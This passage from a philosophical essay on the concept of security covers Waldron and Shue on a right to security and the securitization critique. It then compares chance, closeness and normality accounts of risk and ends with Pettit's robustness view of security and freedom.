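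Perhaps the best case for a communal element concerns disasters that strike everyone together. Policy A leaves each of the thousand townspeople with a 0.5 in 1,000 risk of dying each year. They might face separate dangers, with about one death every two years, or they might all live below a dam that has a 1 in 2,000 chance of bursting each year and killing the whole town. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases. But only the dam threatens to end the town's common life, including its schools, teams and friendships. A person who cares about these things could lose something that her own chance of survival does not measure.

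Waldron's account allows for this, because he treats a community's security as "a complex and structured function of individual safety" rather than a simple sum. To judge how secure a community is, we have to start with how safe each person is, then consider how that safety is distributed, what the state did to bring it about, and how one person's safety depends on another's. But he refuses to replace individual safety with an "amiable communal alternative". Friedman agrees, arguing that in the end a person either is safe or isn't.

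Waldron thinks that some protection is public in the economist's sense and that some aspects of security are communal, but his main conclusion is that we should not assume that everyone in a protected population is protected. Summing up his view as the claim that security is a public good, as people sometimes do, is therefore misleading.

### Shue's argument for a basic right

If each person has a right to security, a government cannot justify leaving some people exposed merely by pointing to a better total. The philosopher Henry Shue gave the best-known argument for such a right in *Basic Rights* (1980). It can be set out in three steps:

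1. If a person has a right to something, she can justifiably demand that society guarantee her actual enjoyment of it against standard threats.
2. Nobody can fully enjoy any right if other people can credibly threaten her with murder, rape or a beating when she tries to use it.
3. So if people have rights to anything at all, they have a right to physical security.

Shue calls a right *basic* if people need it to enjoy all their other rights, and he argues that security is one such right. A right to hold public meetings, for example, is of little use to someone whose enemies will beat her up if she attends one. Shue doesn't mean that security is more valuable or satisfying than everything else. A person may care far more about her religion than about being safe in the street, but she needs that safety to practise it.

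Shue uses "standard threats" to mean common and serious threats that a society can do something about. In his view, people have no right to protection from every conceivable danger, or from the illness and death that come to everyone eventually. This limit makes the right to security possible to satisfy. It also means that a society can fully respect the right while its members still run some risks.

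*Wrong about Rights*, a hostile discussion in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes the right to security as a right not to suffer murder, torture, mayhem, rape or assault. It complains that Shue simply tells his readers they have this right because security is essential for enjoying anything else. Needing something is not the same as having a right to it, but Shue argues conditionally that anyone who already believes in some right, such as a right to vote or to own property, must also accept a right to security. Someone who believes in no rights can reject the argument without contradiction.

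A libertarian may make a better objection to the first step, which is that a right to hold meetings requires other people not to interfere but does not require society to guarantee that the meetings can take place. On that view, a man who beats up the speaker violates her rights, but a state that fails to protect her does not. The disagreement is over whether an unprotected right is worth having, and Shue thought it plainly was not.

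Shue's argument may seem to show that objective security is a basic good in Herington's sense, because he holds that security is necessary for something else of value. Suppose a gang is ready to attack voters in a town, and the police could not stop it. On election day the gang's van breaks down, and everyone votes without learning of the plan. On Shue's account, the danger still kept the townspeople from fully enjoying their right to vote, because nothing guaranteed it.

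It is less clear that their lives went worse as a result. Like the people whose fire engines were out of order, these voters lacked a protection they turned out not to need. Shue's argument gives them a strong complaint against a government that left them exposed, but it does not show that such protection is good for a person in itself. Later writers have tried to support a right to security with the idea of robustness. A person has a good robustly if they have it in the actual circumstances and would still have it in other relevant ones.

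### Does a basic right come first?

Advocates of wider state powers can use Shue's argument in a way he didn't intend. Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, considers the proposal that people should be braver and accept more danger to keep their liberties. If rights are worth nothing without security, that proposal makes no sense, because people can't protect their rights by giving up the security they need to enjoy them.

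Waldron has two replies. The first is that a necessary condition is worth supplying only if the other conditions can also be met. To visit the moon, he would have to start training as an astronaut now, but he has no reason to train because he won't get there whatever he does. Likewise, there is no point in making people secure for the sake of a liberty they will never have.

The second reply is more important. If security matters for the sake of our rights, it would be perverse to devote all our efforts to security and none to the rights themselves. A town that cancelled every election to protect its voters, for example, would deny them the vote that the protection was meant to make safe. We have to divide our efforts between making a right more secure and enjoying it, even if that enjoyment is sometimes precarious.

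Waldron's mention of precarious enjoyment also suggests that "necessary" is too imprecise. Some security may be necessary for voting, but people vote in dangerous places. Baldwin's point about air and water applies here too, since the value of a little more security depends on how much a person already has.

Shue also counts subsistence and some liberties as basic rights, so security cannot take priority over them just because it is a basic right. By subsistence he means such things as clean air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal health care. Friedman similarly complains that in American politics, protection from violence counts as the government's first duty while food, housing and health care have to compete for attention.

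These replies succeed against someone who values security only as a means. Waldron insists that people also value their safety for its own sake, so he cannot settle every conflict between security and liberty by appealing to the purposes security serves. He also doesn't think the conflict disappears because we want our liberties to be secure too. A government may still have to choose between making people's liberties more secure and making their lives more secure.

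### A demand without a limit

Many critics worry more about what governments do in the name of security than about how philosophers define it. People could always be a little safer, so if a state must provide security before all other goods, it will always have a reason to take more power.

The critics can point to many historical examples. Jacobin's *Yours, Mine, but Not Ours* (2012) describes security as the most effective and enduring justification for suppressing rights. Wolfendale, in *The concept of security in political violence*, writes that people have used it to justify acts including war, torture, assassination and detention without charge. The legal scholar Aziz Rana, in *Who Decides on Security?* (2012), writes that American security arrangements have drifted towards greater executive power despite more than six decades of reform attempts.

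Scholars of international relations such as Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver explain this pattern with a theory of *securitization*. On their theory, calling something a security issue is an act, like making a promise. Wæver writes that "it is by labelling something a security issue that it becomes one". A politician who does this presents the issue as a threat to some group's existence, and if the public goes along, it will accept exceptional powers that it would ordinarily refuse.

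Crawford, who reports this theory, adds that security tends to take over discussion of other subjects. Governments now discuss hunger as "food security", and they may come to value housing or education mainly as ways of preventing crime. He grants that bad schools may lead to crime, but points out that good schools would be worth having even if bad ones did not cause it.

The idea that people can lose security to dangers they never notice seems to make matters worse, because a government that warns of a hidden danger is hard to refute. If an attack comes, the government was right, and if none comes, it can say that its measures worked or that the country was lucky. Citizens can't object that they feel secure, because on this view their feelings don't settle the question.

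One answer is that the critics' conclusion depends on giving security absolute priority, which few of the philosophers who value it do. Waldron explicitly rejects such priority. Shue's guarantee covers only standard threats, so it does not justify the state in pursuing every remaining risk. Security, like health, can be important, and we can always have more of it, without its being worth every sacrifice.

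Another answer is that emergency powers take away people's security as well as their liberty. Waldron describes the case of Maher Arar, an innocent Canadian engineer whom American officials arrested in 2002 while he was changing planes in New York. They sent him to Syria, where the authorities held him for a year and tortured him. Any assessment of how such a policy affects security has to include its effects on Arar and on everyone else whom officials might mistake for a terrorist. If security belongs to each person, it is a reason to limit the state's powers as well as to grant them.

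Crawford takes the critics' warnings seriously but would keep the concept, because he thinks people need some security for a stable economy, a lively community and a flourishing life. He argues for a "sustainable" security that would be just and legitimate, would not erode other values, and would let people live confidently with some risk.

The objective sense of security also gives citizens a way to resist false alarms. Calling a harmless thing a threat can't make it dangerous, though Wæver's claim may be true of how an issue becomes a matter of security *politics*. Bao's heart was dangerous although nobody had called it so. A politician's speech about a nonexistent threat doesn't change how safe the public is. Citizens can therefore demand evidence that a danger is real and that the proposed measure would reduce it. That demand protects them little if the evidence is secret, or if nobody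 can explain what it means to say that an attack that never happened had a certain chance of happening.

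## Measuring security by chance, closeness and normality

When officials tell the public that it narrowly escaped an attack, they are making a claim about an attack that did not happen. If the claim is true, some fact must make it true, just as some fact must make it true that Bao's heart was dangerous during the ten years it beat normally. Most writers on risk look for that fact in the probability of the harm. Some philosophers look instead at how little would have had to change for the harm to occur, or at whether the harm would have called for an explanation.

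### Security as a chance

Herington defines a person's objective security in a good, at a given time, as the objective probability that she will enjoy it, given the state of the world at that time. If Ch_t stands for the chances as they are at time t, the definition is:

Security of S in G at t = Ch_t(S will enjoy G)

The state of the world includes facts that nobody knows. The laboratory's mistake therefore changed Bao's beliefs but not her security. If the defect had healed by itself when she was thirty-five, her security would have risen to Carol's level without her noticing.

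The number depends heavily on which good we ask about. If we ignore every other cause of death, Bao's chance of surviving n more years is 0.7^n. Her chance of reaching forty is 2.8 percent at thirty, about 17 percent at thirty-five, 70 percent at thirty-nine and 100 percent on her fortieth birthday. Yet her heart is no healthier at thirty-nine than at thirty, and at both ages her chance of living *another ten years* is 2.8 percent. Her security in having another decade, which never increases, seems closer to what people have in mind when they ask whether someone's life is secure.

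No single figure describes a person's security in a good that comes in amounts, because it also depends on the amount we ask about. One of Herington's examples is an annual income of at least $20,000. Suppose two workers each have a 90 percent chance of earning that much, but if they fall short, one will earn $19,000 and the other nothing. They are equally secure in an income of $20,000, but only the first is sure of earning at least $10,000.

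### Being bound to enjoy a good

Daemen objects that a probability is a scale, not a condition. She wants to know what security does for people, and a scale has no effects. For example, weighing 150 kilograms may hurt someone's knees, but weight as such doesn't. She therefore defines security as the top of the scale. A person has it if she is *bound* to enjoy the good, meaning that an observer who knew all the relevant facts about the present would predict that she will enjoy it. Daemen's doctoral thesis, *Just to be sure?* (2024), compares security with ideals such as democracy, which people define as "rule by the people" and not as a degree of anything.

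Daemen accepts that security comes in degrees and measures them by objective probability, so she and Herington will rank Bao and Carol in the same order. Herington could also answer that *having a 2.8 percent chance* is as much a condition as weighing 150 kilograms. The two definitions differ more over whether a person is secure than over how secure they are. For Daemen, a person with a 99.9 percent chance comes very close to being secure. Herington's definition gives only the probability, so a yes or no answer requires adding a threshold.

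Stephen John had also defined security by the top of the scale, in a 2011 article that both of them discuss. On his definition, a person has complete physical security if and only if a belief that she will go on meeting her vital needs across the range of plausible futures would be warranted and true. She does not have to hold this belief. A vital need is anything she must have to achieve a normal level of physical functioning. For John, warrant depends on how the world is, not on the person's evidence, so Bao lacks it despite her clean medical report, while Dina has it even though she wrongly thinks that her heart is defective.

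Herington argues that this definition reduces to his own. If warrant depends only on the world, a person has it when she will meet her needs across the plausible futures. He takes this to mean that she is objectively certain, or nearly certain, to meet them.

The reduction is only approximate, because a nearly certain belief can still be false. Someone with a 99.99 percent chance of staying healthy may fall ill. If she does, she was highly secure on Herington's definition but never had complete security on John's, because the belief that she would stay healthy was false. The word "plausible" causes more trouble. A thousand different futures might each have a 1 in 10,000 chance and seem too implausible to count, yet together they have a 10 percent chance. A person could then meet her needs in every plausible future and still have a 10 percent chance of not meeting them. We can rule this out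 by stipulating that the "plausible" futures together cover nearly all of the probability, but a future might also be implausible for some reason other than its odds.

### If the future is already fixed

All this assumes that there are chances between 0 and 1, which a strict determinist denies. If the laws of nature allow only one future, Bao at thirty was as secure against heart failure as Carol, and anyone who suffers a harm never had any security against it. Daemen's definition has the same problem, since an observer who knew enough about the present and the laws would have predicted that Bao would survive.

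Herington treats the future as open because there may be irreducible indeterminacy in the world, or because the best account of its laws may include some that are not deterministic. This view makes the existence of objective security depend on a question in physics and metaphysics. It may also give the wrong numbers. A doctor's figure of 30 percent would normally come from the records of patients with the same defect. The chance given the exact state of Bao's body on a particular morning could be much closer to 0 or 1, even if atoms decay at random.

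Another way out is a reading of probability that is compatible with determinism. Herington says that his definition suits most of the standard readings, including the one that defines probability as long-run frequency. If 30 percent of people with Bao's defect die each year, then her yearly risk is 30 percent, whether or not the laws of nature already determined which of them would die. But Bao belongs to many groups. Among people who share her defect, age and habits, the figure might be 20 percent or 40 percent. She is presumably the only person exactly like her in every respect, and in that group nobody's heart failed. A frequentist has to say which group determines her security, and cannot work this out from the frequencies alone.

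A third reply is that every judgment of risk refers to some body of evidence, usually the speaker's (Ebert, Smith and Durbach 2020, *Varieties of Risk*). Even in a deterministic world, limited evidence can support a risk estimate of 30 percent. But it is hard to say whose evidence matters for *objective* security. Bao was safe given her own evidence, in great danger given the true scan, and, if determinism is true, safe given all the facts.

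Martin Smith, one of the three, took up this question in *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023). He suggests that we sometimes judge a risk relative to a person's evidence together with certain important facts she doesn't know. Suppose someone has bet on heads and says there is a high risk of tails, unaware that the coin has two heads. In one sense her claim is false because of a fact about the coin, not about how it landed.

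This reply fits Bao's case well. When people say that she was in danger, they count the hidden defect but ignore whatever microscopic facts determined that it would not harm her. The reply seems the least problematic of those available, because it does not depend on what physics discovers or make security depend on what the person herself believes. But it requires us to choose which hidden facts to count, so objective security is less independent of our point of view than Herington's definition suggests.

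### How little would have to change

In *Risk* (2015), Duncan Pritchard argued that probability is the wrong thing to measure. He asks us to imagine a hidden bomb that will explode only if six particular numbers come up in the national lottery, at odds of fourteen million to one. A second bomb will explode only if three bizarre things happen: the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates the same odds for all three happening together. He thinks the first bomb is still far riskier, because it would explode if just a few coloured balls fell differently.

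Pritchard's account uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. One world is closer to ours than another if less would have to change to turn our world into it. The risk of a harm depends on how close the closest world is in which the harm occurs. Philosophers call this the modal account of risk, and it does not rely on chances. Even if a lottery machine obeys deterministic laws, a tiny difference in where the balls started would have produced another result. Bao's death could have been close in the same way, even if her survival was inevitable given exactly how things stood.

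Di Yang argues that closeness accounts only appear independent of probability and ultimately reduce to it. It is hard to say how much has to change for an event to occur without relying on some idea of how likely it is. A different lottery draw seems a small change, but so does a footballer's foot striking the ball a centimetre to the left.

### Whether the harm would need explaining

The other alternative to chance develops Smith's earlier work on normality. If a car fails to start and the driver says "that's not normal", he usually means that there must be some explanation, such as a dead battery, and not just that it rarely happens. A particular set of lottery numbers also comes up very rarely, but nobody looks for a special explanation when it does, since some set had to come up.

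On the normality account, a harm is riskier the more normal the most normal world in which the evidence holds and the harm occurs. This means that the less special explanation a harm would need, the higher its risk. If Carol's heart had suddenly stopped, her doctors would have searched for the cause, whereas anyone who knew of Bao's defect would already have had the explanation if Bao's heart had stopped.

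Carol therefore seems to have been more secure against heart failure than Bao, whether we measure security by chance, closeness or normality. To choose between these accounts, we need cases in which the odds are equal.

### Two devices with equal odds

Suppose two women each live beside an explosive device that will kill her if it fires, and neither knows about it. The first device fires if one particular ticket wins a lottery with a million tickets. The second fires only if three independent safeguards all fail, and each has a one in a hundred chance of failing. Its chance of firing is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, which is also one in a million.

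If we measure security by chance, the two women are equally secure. On the closeness account, the woman who lives near the lottery device is less secure, because only the draw has to go differently to kill her, whereas three separate things have to go wrong to kill the other woman. The lottery device's neighbour is also less secure on the normality account, because a winning ticket would not need explaining, while the failure of all three safeguards would.

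The verdicts depend on how the safeguards work. Suppose that each safeguard draws a ball from a drum of a hundred and fails if it draws number 7. Three such drums have a million equally likely combinations, so the second device would also be a lottery. The combination in which all three safeguards fail would need no more explanation than any other, so their failure wouldn't be abnormal. On the normality account, the two devices would no longer differ.

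The closeness and normality accounts have more trouble when the odds differ. Ebert and colleagues describe a third bomb, which explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 come up, at odds of roughly a billion to one. Both accounts count it as just as risky as Pritchard's lottery bomb, and riskier than the bomb set off by his chain of bizarre events, although it is the least likely of the three to explode. The same thing happens if Pritchard's lottery has a billion tickets.

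The opposite problem arises when small risks accumulate. On both rival accounts, the risk of *one or other* of two harms is never higher than the greater of the two individual risks. Ebert and colleagues see some attraction in this because people often reason this way. A man may conclude that he is unlikely to be late for work because his car is unlikely to break down and a traffic jam is unlikely too. Regulators seem to reason the same way when they disregard every hazard below a certain threshold. But suppose a woman lives among a million safeguard devices, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of firing. The probability that at least one fires is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent.

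| | Chance that she dies | Risk by closeness | Risk by normality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery with a million tickets | 1 in a million | High | High |
| Three safeguards | 1 in a million | Lower | Lower |
| Lottery with a billion tickets | 1 in a billion | High | High |
| A million safeguard devices | 63 percent | Lower | Lower |

The closeness column assumes that no device fires. The last row is a serious objection to using closeness or normality as the only measure of security, because a woman who will probably be dead by the end of the week is not secure, even if each way she might die is strange.

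### When the harm does occur

Another problem with closeness is that it implies that any harm that actually happens was at maximal risk of happening, because no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. Ava, Bao and Carol all died in a car accident, so each was at maximal risk of that death, however carefully they and everyone else drove. By this measure, a cautious driver killed by a falling tree was as much at risk of her death as a man who died driving blindfolded was of his.

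Ebert and colleagues think this makes the account useless for decisions. Someone about to drill into the wall of an old house wants to know the risk that it contains asbestos. On the closeness account, the risk can be low only if there is no asbestos, so she can't call it low without first judging whether there is any. Pritchard replied in 2022 that they had confused the actual risk with a reasonable estimate of it based on limited information. Smith answered that the reply doesn't help, because someone who isn't yet entitled to judge that the wall is free of asbestos can't be entitled to judge that the risk is low.

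Grossi (2025), in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, defends the strange conclusion. He points out that a person who gets shot was not safe from being shot, so if risk is the opposite of safety in this sense, she was at risk whatever the odds were. He also imagines a man who has lived for more than a month in a house with enough nuclear waste buried in the garden to kill anyone who stays that long. The man is clearly at high risk of dying from radiation, so Grossi asks how the risk that there is waste in his garden could be low.

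The word "safe" has this use, and John's definition of complete security, which requires the belief to be true, is similar. But Grossi's argument is about harms and hazards that are really there, and people must also be able to have different degrees of objective security before an outcome, as the cautious driver had more of it than the blindfolded one. Grossi holds that both notions of risk, including the probabilistic one, are legitimate.

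Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, argue that closeness and normality share a fault, since a single world can make a harm maximally risky. An atom of uranium-238 has a chance of less than one in four billion of decaying in the next year, but its decay would be neither remote nor abnormal. They propose that risk depends both on how close the worlds are in which the harm occurs and on what proportion of all worlds they make up. On this account, a billion-ticket lottery is less risky than a million-ticket one. Grossi objects that their account, like any that gives extra weight to the actual world, makes a bet on one face of a fair die slightly riskier merely because the die later lands on that face.

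### What people say about such cases

Pritchard presented his verdict on the two bombs as obvious. Ebert and colleagues tested it by giving almost exactly his wording to 106 native English speakers in Britain, whom they recruited online and paid £0.30 each. They dropped one who had a background in philosophy. On a single page, they asked the remaining 105 which bomb they would prefer if they lived nearby, and which was more likely to go off, in the sense of carrying a higher risk.

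| | Preference | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Against the lottery bomb | 55 preferred the chain of events | 34 judged the lottery riskier |
| Against the chain of events | 17 preferred the lottery | 10 judged the chain riskier |
| Neither | 33 had no preference | 61 judged the risks equal |

Most people therefore judged the risks equal, as the probabilistic account predicts, although about a third agreed with Pritchard. People's preferences followed a different pattern from their risk judgments. Of the 55 who would rather live near the second bomb, about 38 percent still said that the two risks were the same.

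Ebert and colleagues suggest several explanations that are consistent with the probabilistic account. People can imagine six numbers coming up more easily than the Queen breaking into Polish, and they tend to think events are likelier when they can easily imagine them. Some participants may also have doubted the stated odds. A bookmaker quoted the researchers 5,000 to 1 against a ten-goal win like the one in the story, and if all three events were that improbable, and independent, the odds against the chain would be 125 billion to one. Hirvelä and Paterson reply that people normally use such mental shortcuts when they don't know the relevant facts, whereas these participants had been told the probabilities.

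That reply is weaker if people did not believe what they were told. A story with three safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred would be a better test, because those figures are easier to believe. One small survey about one pair of stories gives no good reason to abandon chance as a measure of risk. It does suggest that people can care about more in a dangerous situation than how likely they think the harm is.

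Ebert and colleagues conclude that the ordinary idea of risk may contain notions of both probability and normality, each with its own standards. Of the three measures, chance seems the best for how much objective security a person has, because only chance reflects both longer odds and the accumulation of small risks. But suppose someone secretly removes the three safeguards from the second device and connects it to a million-ticket lottery. The woman next door is exactly as likely to survive as before. On Herington's definition she has lost no security, yet many people would say she has lost her protection.

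## Security as robustness across different circumstances

When the device next door had three safeguards, the woman would have survived the failure of any one or two of them. There was about a 3 percent chance that at least one would fail, and even then she would almost certainly have been unharmed. Once somebody connects the device to a lottery, a single unlucky draw would kill her. Her survival is then no less likely, but it is less robust because fewer things have to go wrong for her to die.

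The political philosopher Philip Pettit built a theory of value around robustness in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015). He writes about love, virtue and respect rather than security in general, but his theory suggests a definition of security that does not depend on chance and a reason to care about security even when no harm occurs.

### Thin goods and rich goods

Pettit (2012), in *A Question for Tomorrow*, traces the idea to his work on political freedom. Suppose a woman can choose X, Y or Z, and she picks X and nobody stops her. She may still not have been free, because someone may have been ready to stop her if she had picked Y. Isaiah Berlin compared options to doors and held that a free person needs all the doors open, including those she never tries. Freedom therefore depends on what would have happened if she had chosen differently, as well as on what did happen.

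Love, like security, requires robustness across different circumstances. In Oscar Wilde's *The Importance of Being Earnest*, Gwendolen believes that her fiancé Jack is called Ernest, and declares that she could not love a man with any other name. People's names rarely change, so Jack might enjoy her affection for life. He is still dismayed, because affection that depends on a name isn't love. The scene is funny because the audience sees this immediately and Gwendolen doesn't.

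Pettit calls things like affection, care and truth-telling *thin* goods, which one person can give another from any motive. A swindler, for example, gives his customer truth-telling whenever the truth suits him. A *rich* good consists in providing a thin good robustly, which means across a range of possible circumstances, including the actual ones. Love robustly provides care, friendship provides favour, honesty provides truth-telling, and respect provides restraint, which means not interfering with another person's basic liberties.

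Pettit argues that circumstances which never arise can matter to someone because the person who receives a rich good enjoys something actual, the other person's disposition to treat her well. He compares this disposition to antibodies. Someone with the right antibodies is immune now, even if the virus never reaches her, because her immunity consists in having them.

### Which circumstances count

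Even a devoted friend would not help in every conceivable situation, so Pettit limits the range in three ways:

- *Priming.* There has to be an occasion for the thin good. An honest person doesn't have to utter as many truths as possible. She has to tell the truth when someone asks her, or when it matters that she speak up.
- *Support.* The reasons for providing the thin good must still outweigh the reasons against it. A woman who goes to hospital with a medical emergency, instead of taking soup to a sick friend, has not failed as a friend.
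- *Modesty.* The disposition itself must still be there. Two people can be friends now even though neither would bring the other soup if their friendship had already come to a natural end.

The modesty limit seems to count some care as love when it isn't. Suppose a gold-digger takes good care of a rich man but would leave him if he lost his money. If losing the money would destroy her disposition to care for him, the modesty limit excludes every circumstance in which he is poor, and her care counts as love. Pettit answers that a disposition doesn't disappear just because there is no opportunity to act on it. The woman was always disposed to live off the man's money, and she would still have that disposition if he had none.

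This answer works well for the gold-digger but less well for Gwendolen. Her affection may be entirely sincere until she learns Jack's name, and then end. To deny that she loved him, we seem to need a view about which reasons for falling out of love are compatible with having been in love, and we can't derive that view from a list of possible circumstances.

### A definition of security

If we apply the same structure to security, the thin good is the absence of some harm, or the possession of whatever the harm would take away. The definition is then:

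A subject S is robustly secure in a good G at a time t if and only if S has G at t and would still have G in every relevant variation on the circumstances at t.

In the town whose fire engines had a hidden fault, no fire broke out, so every household kept its home. But if a fire had started, homes would have burned. On this definition, the townspeople lost their robust security when the fault developed and regained it at the next service, without noticing either change. The definition therefore supports two claims in the argument about unrealized risk, that security is more than the absence of harm and that a risk removes security whether or not anyone knows about it.

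Pettit's limits carry over to the fire brigade fairly easily. Only circumstances with a fire test the brigade, and it may let a shed burn to save a school. The modesty limit needs more thought. When we ask whether someone is a true friend, we hold her goodwill fixed and ask what it would lead her to do. But someone who lives beside a powerful and violent man wants more than his present goodwill, because she wants to be safe from him even if he turns against her.

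Pettit recognizes this in the case of respect, which ideally requires that people be constrained by law as well as well disposed. To assess security, then, we should hold a person's protection fixed and vary the feelings of possible attackers. We must also exclude sham protection. Just as the gold-digger's care is not love, a guard who would take the first bribe is no protection against anyone who can afford one.

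This definition resembles closeness accounts of risk, but on those accounts, risk depends only on how close the nearest harmful circumstance is. Here we first determine which variations are relevant, and these may include far-fetched ones.

### Two unreliable friends

Robustness and a high chance of escaping harm often go together, since good protection usually makes harm unlikely. Herington describes an exception. Your friend cares about you only because you are enormously rich, and you are very unlikely ever to lose your money. Her care will probably last, but it isn't robust, because she would not care for you if you were poor.

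Conversely, imagine another friend who would stand by you if you became poor, ill or disgraced, but who has Bao's heart defect and will probably die within two years. If the rich person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the money this year, and we ignore all other risks, the two friendships compare as follows.

| | Chance that the care lasts a year | Would it survive your losing your money? |
|---|---|---|
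| Friend who cares about your wealth | 99.9 percent | No |
| Loyal friend with a heart defect | 70 percent | Yes |

Herington explains the difference by distinguishing possible futures from counterfactuals. The chance that a friend's care will last depends on how the world could go from here, while the robustness of her care depends on how she would treat you now if circumstances were different. A billionaire may have almost no chance of becoming poor, but we can still ask how his friends would treat him if he were.

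The loyal friend's care counts as robust only because we left her own death off the list of relevant changes. Robustness is always relative to particular changes, so a person's security can be robust against a friend's change of heart but not against the friend's death. Baldwin's demand that we specify the threats applies here at least as strongly as it does to accounts of security based on chance.

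But the two measures would differ even if everyone agreed on the list. To work out the chance of keeping a good, we weight each possible change by its probability, so a very unlikely change hardly matters. We count unlikely changes as much as likely ones when deciding whether someone has the good robustly. Pettit calls this "probabilistic insensitivity", and his critics doubt that it makes sense.

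### Can probability do the work?

Pettit's theory of freedom is *republican*: a person is unfree if anyone has the power to interfere with her choices at will, even if they never use it. Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson criticized this view in *Freedom from Fear* (2007). According to *Being Free, Feeling Free*, an essay on race, gender and republican freedom, they are among the writers who hold that people are unfree in proportion to how likely interference is.

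Ian Carter similarly argues, in a passage quoted in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, that people in someone else's power are less free even if that person leaves them alone, because as a matter of empirical fact they are more likely to suffer interference than they otherwise would be. A lucky outcome does not cancel this loss of freedom. *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* (Shnayderman 2012) explains that, on this view, if someone correctly states the probability of interference at a given time, nothing that happens later shows that the statement was wrong.

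So we don't need robustness to explain how an unrealized risk can reduce security, since Bao's survival doesn't change what her chances were at thirty. If we need robustness at all, it must be to explain cases where someone's chances are good but she still lacks some security.

Pettit answered Goodin and Jackson in *Freedom and Probability*, and his 2012 essay illustrates the kind of case he has in mind with doors that a person might choose. He writes that for the person to be free, the doors "must be open, period", and that it is not enough for each door to be likely to be open in proportion to how likely the person is to choose it.

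Suppose a worker can join any of three trade unions, but his employer tolerates only one and would sack him for joining either of the others. He is 98 percent likely to pick the tolerated one, so he has only a 2 percent chance of losing his job. If he comes to dislike the other two unions, that chance falls to zero. It would be strange to conclude that he has become freer, since his employer has the same power over him.

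Defenders of chance can avoid this conclusion by considering how likely the employer would be to sack the worker *if* he joined each union, rather than the overall chance that he will be sacked. For two of the three unions, the sack is certain, however unlikely he is to join them. This seems a better measure of his freedom, but defenders who adopt it concede part of Pettit's case, because it gives full weight to choices that he will almost certainly never make.

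Suppose the worker flatters his employer so well that the employer would let him join any union. His chance of being fired is then close to zero whichever union he joins. Pettit still considers him unfree, because his options stay open only as long as a powerful employer likes him. Pettit compares such a person to a horse given free rein with its rider still in the saddle. Carter's answer was that people in this position usually run a higher risk of interference, but this worker is an exception.

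The flatterer's chance of keeping his job seems to be a different measure of his security from robustness, which concerns whether keeping it depends on somebody's mood. People who think he has nothing left to complain about should be content to measure his security by chance alone, but that view seems less plausible.

### Why care about unlikely circumstances?

Pettit explains the value of robustness by contrasting vaccination with the law. People get vaccinated to make an illness less likely, and a lower probability is all they want when the outcome depends on nature. But they are glad of the law's protection even when everyone around them is well disposed. Here the outcome depends on other people's free choices, and they want to be safe from those people's weakness, whims and sudden hostility, however unlikely these are.

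A woman may have no reason to reduce the chance that her husband will leave her if she gains weight, because that chance is already tiny. Yet she may be glad that he loves her in a way that does not depend on her weight at all.

In *The Value of Robustness*, Ferguson (2018) rejects this explanation. He doubts that robustness makes people less vulnerable to one another, since a friend who can give up her friendly disposition can still let you down. People who fall in love also often become more vulnerable overall, but value the love anyway. He thinks we value robustness because it makes us more likely to enjoy a certain kind of benefit.

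Pettit replies that he was trying to explain why people who already value love and honesty care about improbable circumstances as much as probable ones, not why love and honesty are valuable. It is good that someone keeps a promise to you, but that doesn't mean it was good that she made it. Likewise, a love affair may leave a man more vulnerable than he was when single, but once he is in it, he depends on his partner's care, and it matters a great deal whether she acts out of love.

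He adds that protection doesn't have to be absolute. A woman who loves her partner could stop loving him, but while she loves him, she doesn't reconsider whether to withhold care each time it becomes inconvenient. He is therefore safer with her than with someone who would.

Finally, Pettit thinks his view and Ferguson's converge. Ferguson holds that we want as many acts of love as possible, not merely as many acts of care. But performing an act of love means acting from a loving disposition, and acting from that disposition means providing care robustly.

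This agreement is rather too easy. If the benefit Ferguson wants to make more probable is love, robustness is already part of it, and he hasn't explained why we value robustness. If the benefit is only care, the rich person in Herington's example has almost nothing to regret, because they have a 99.9 percent chance of getting it. Yet most people who discovered they had a friend like that would think they had been missing something important. So the example supports Pettit, at least about friendship.

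Pettit's explanation is much weaker in the case of the woman beside the device, because no one's choice decides whether the device goes off. It gives her no more reason than Ferguson's does to prefer three safeguards to a lottery with the same odds. People may prefer the safeguards because they are thinking of real machines. When one of three safeguards fails, an engineer can notice and repair it before the other two fail, which lowers the chance of an explosion. If we stipulate that nobody ever inspects the device, the preference seems much harder to defend.

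Other people's dispositions can also make harm more robust. Lazar (2017) argues in *Risky Killing* that it is worse to kill an innocent person by a riskier act than by a less risky one, partly because the riskier act does more to undermine the victim's security. Suppose that two hunters each shoot at a shape in the bushes and kill a man. The first fired when there was a 10 percent chance that the shape was a person, and the second when the chance was 80 percent. The second hunter's victim was exposed to someone who would have shot him in many circumstances in which the first hunter would have held his fire. If that exposure is a loss of security, a man whom the second hunter narrowly misses seems to suffer it too.

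### Nobody is safe in every circumstance

The most common objection to robust freedom is that nobody could have it. Even under the rule of law, a rogue police officer, a mugger, an enraged spouse or a dictator with nuclear weapons could attack you. *Being Free, Feeling Free* lists these examples and names Thomas Simpson, Ian Carter and Ronen Shnayderman among the philosophers who conclude that republican freedom is impossible. Even if we protect everyone against each individual attacker, enough people could still join forces to overpower the protectors.

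The objection applies equally to security understood as robustness. If the relevant circumstances include every possible attack, nobody has ever been secure, so no risk could take anyone's security away.

Pettit can't easily reply by excluding wildly improbable attacks, because his theory gives unlikely circumstances full weight. Excluding them would let probability decide who is secure. He says that the range of relevant circumstances depends on context and that intuition has to help fix its boundaries, but this gives little help in a disputed case.

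Another reply appeals to what attackers could get away with. In Pettit's theory, one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere with relative impunity, meaning without much difficulty, legal consequences or even embarrassment. A mugger in a well-policed town can attack people, but not with impunity. This makes republican freedom look achievable. The reply works for employers and husbands, who usually have something to lose. It works much less well for security against terrorism, because a suicide bomber does not care what the courts would do to him, and his victims would be dead before any court could act.

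The best reply is that robustness comes in degrees. Pettit himself says that extra security may consist only in more protection, not absolute protection. Suppose that in one village any resident could murder another and escape punishment, while in a second a murderer would need fifty accomplices, including the police. Nobody in either village is safe in every circumstance, but people in the second are safe in many more.

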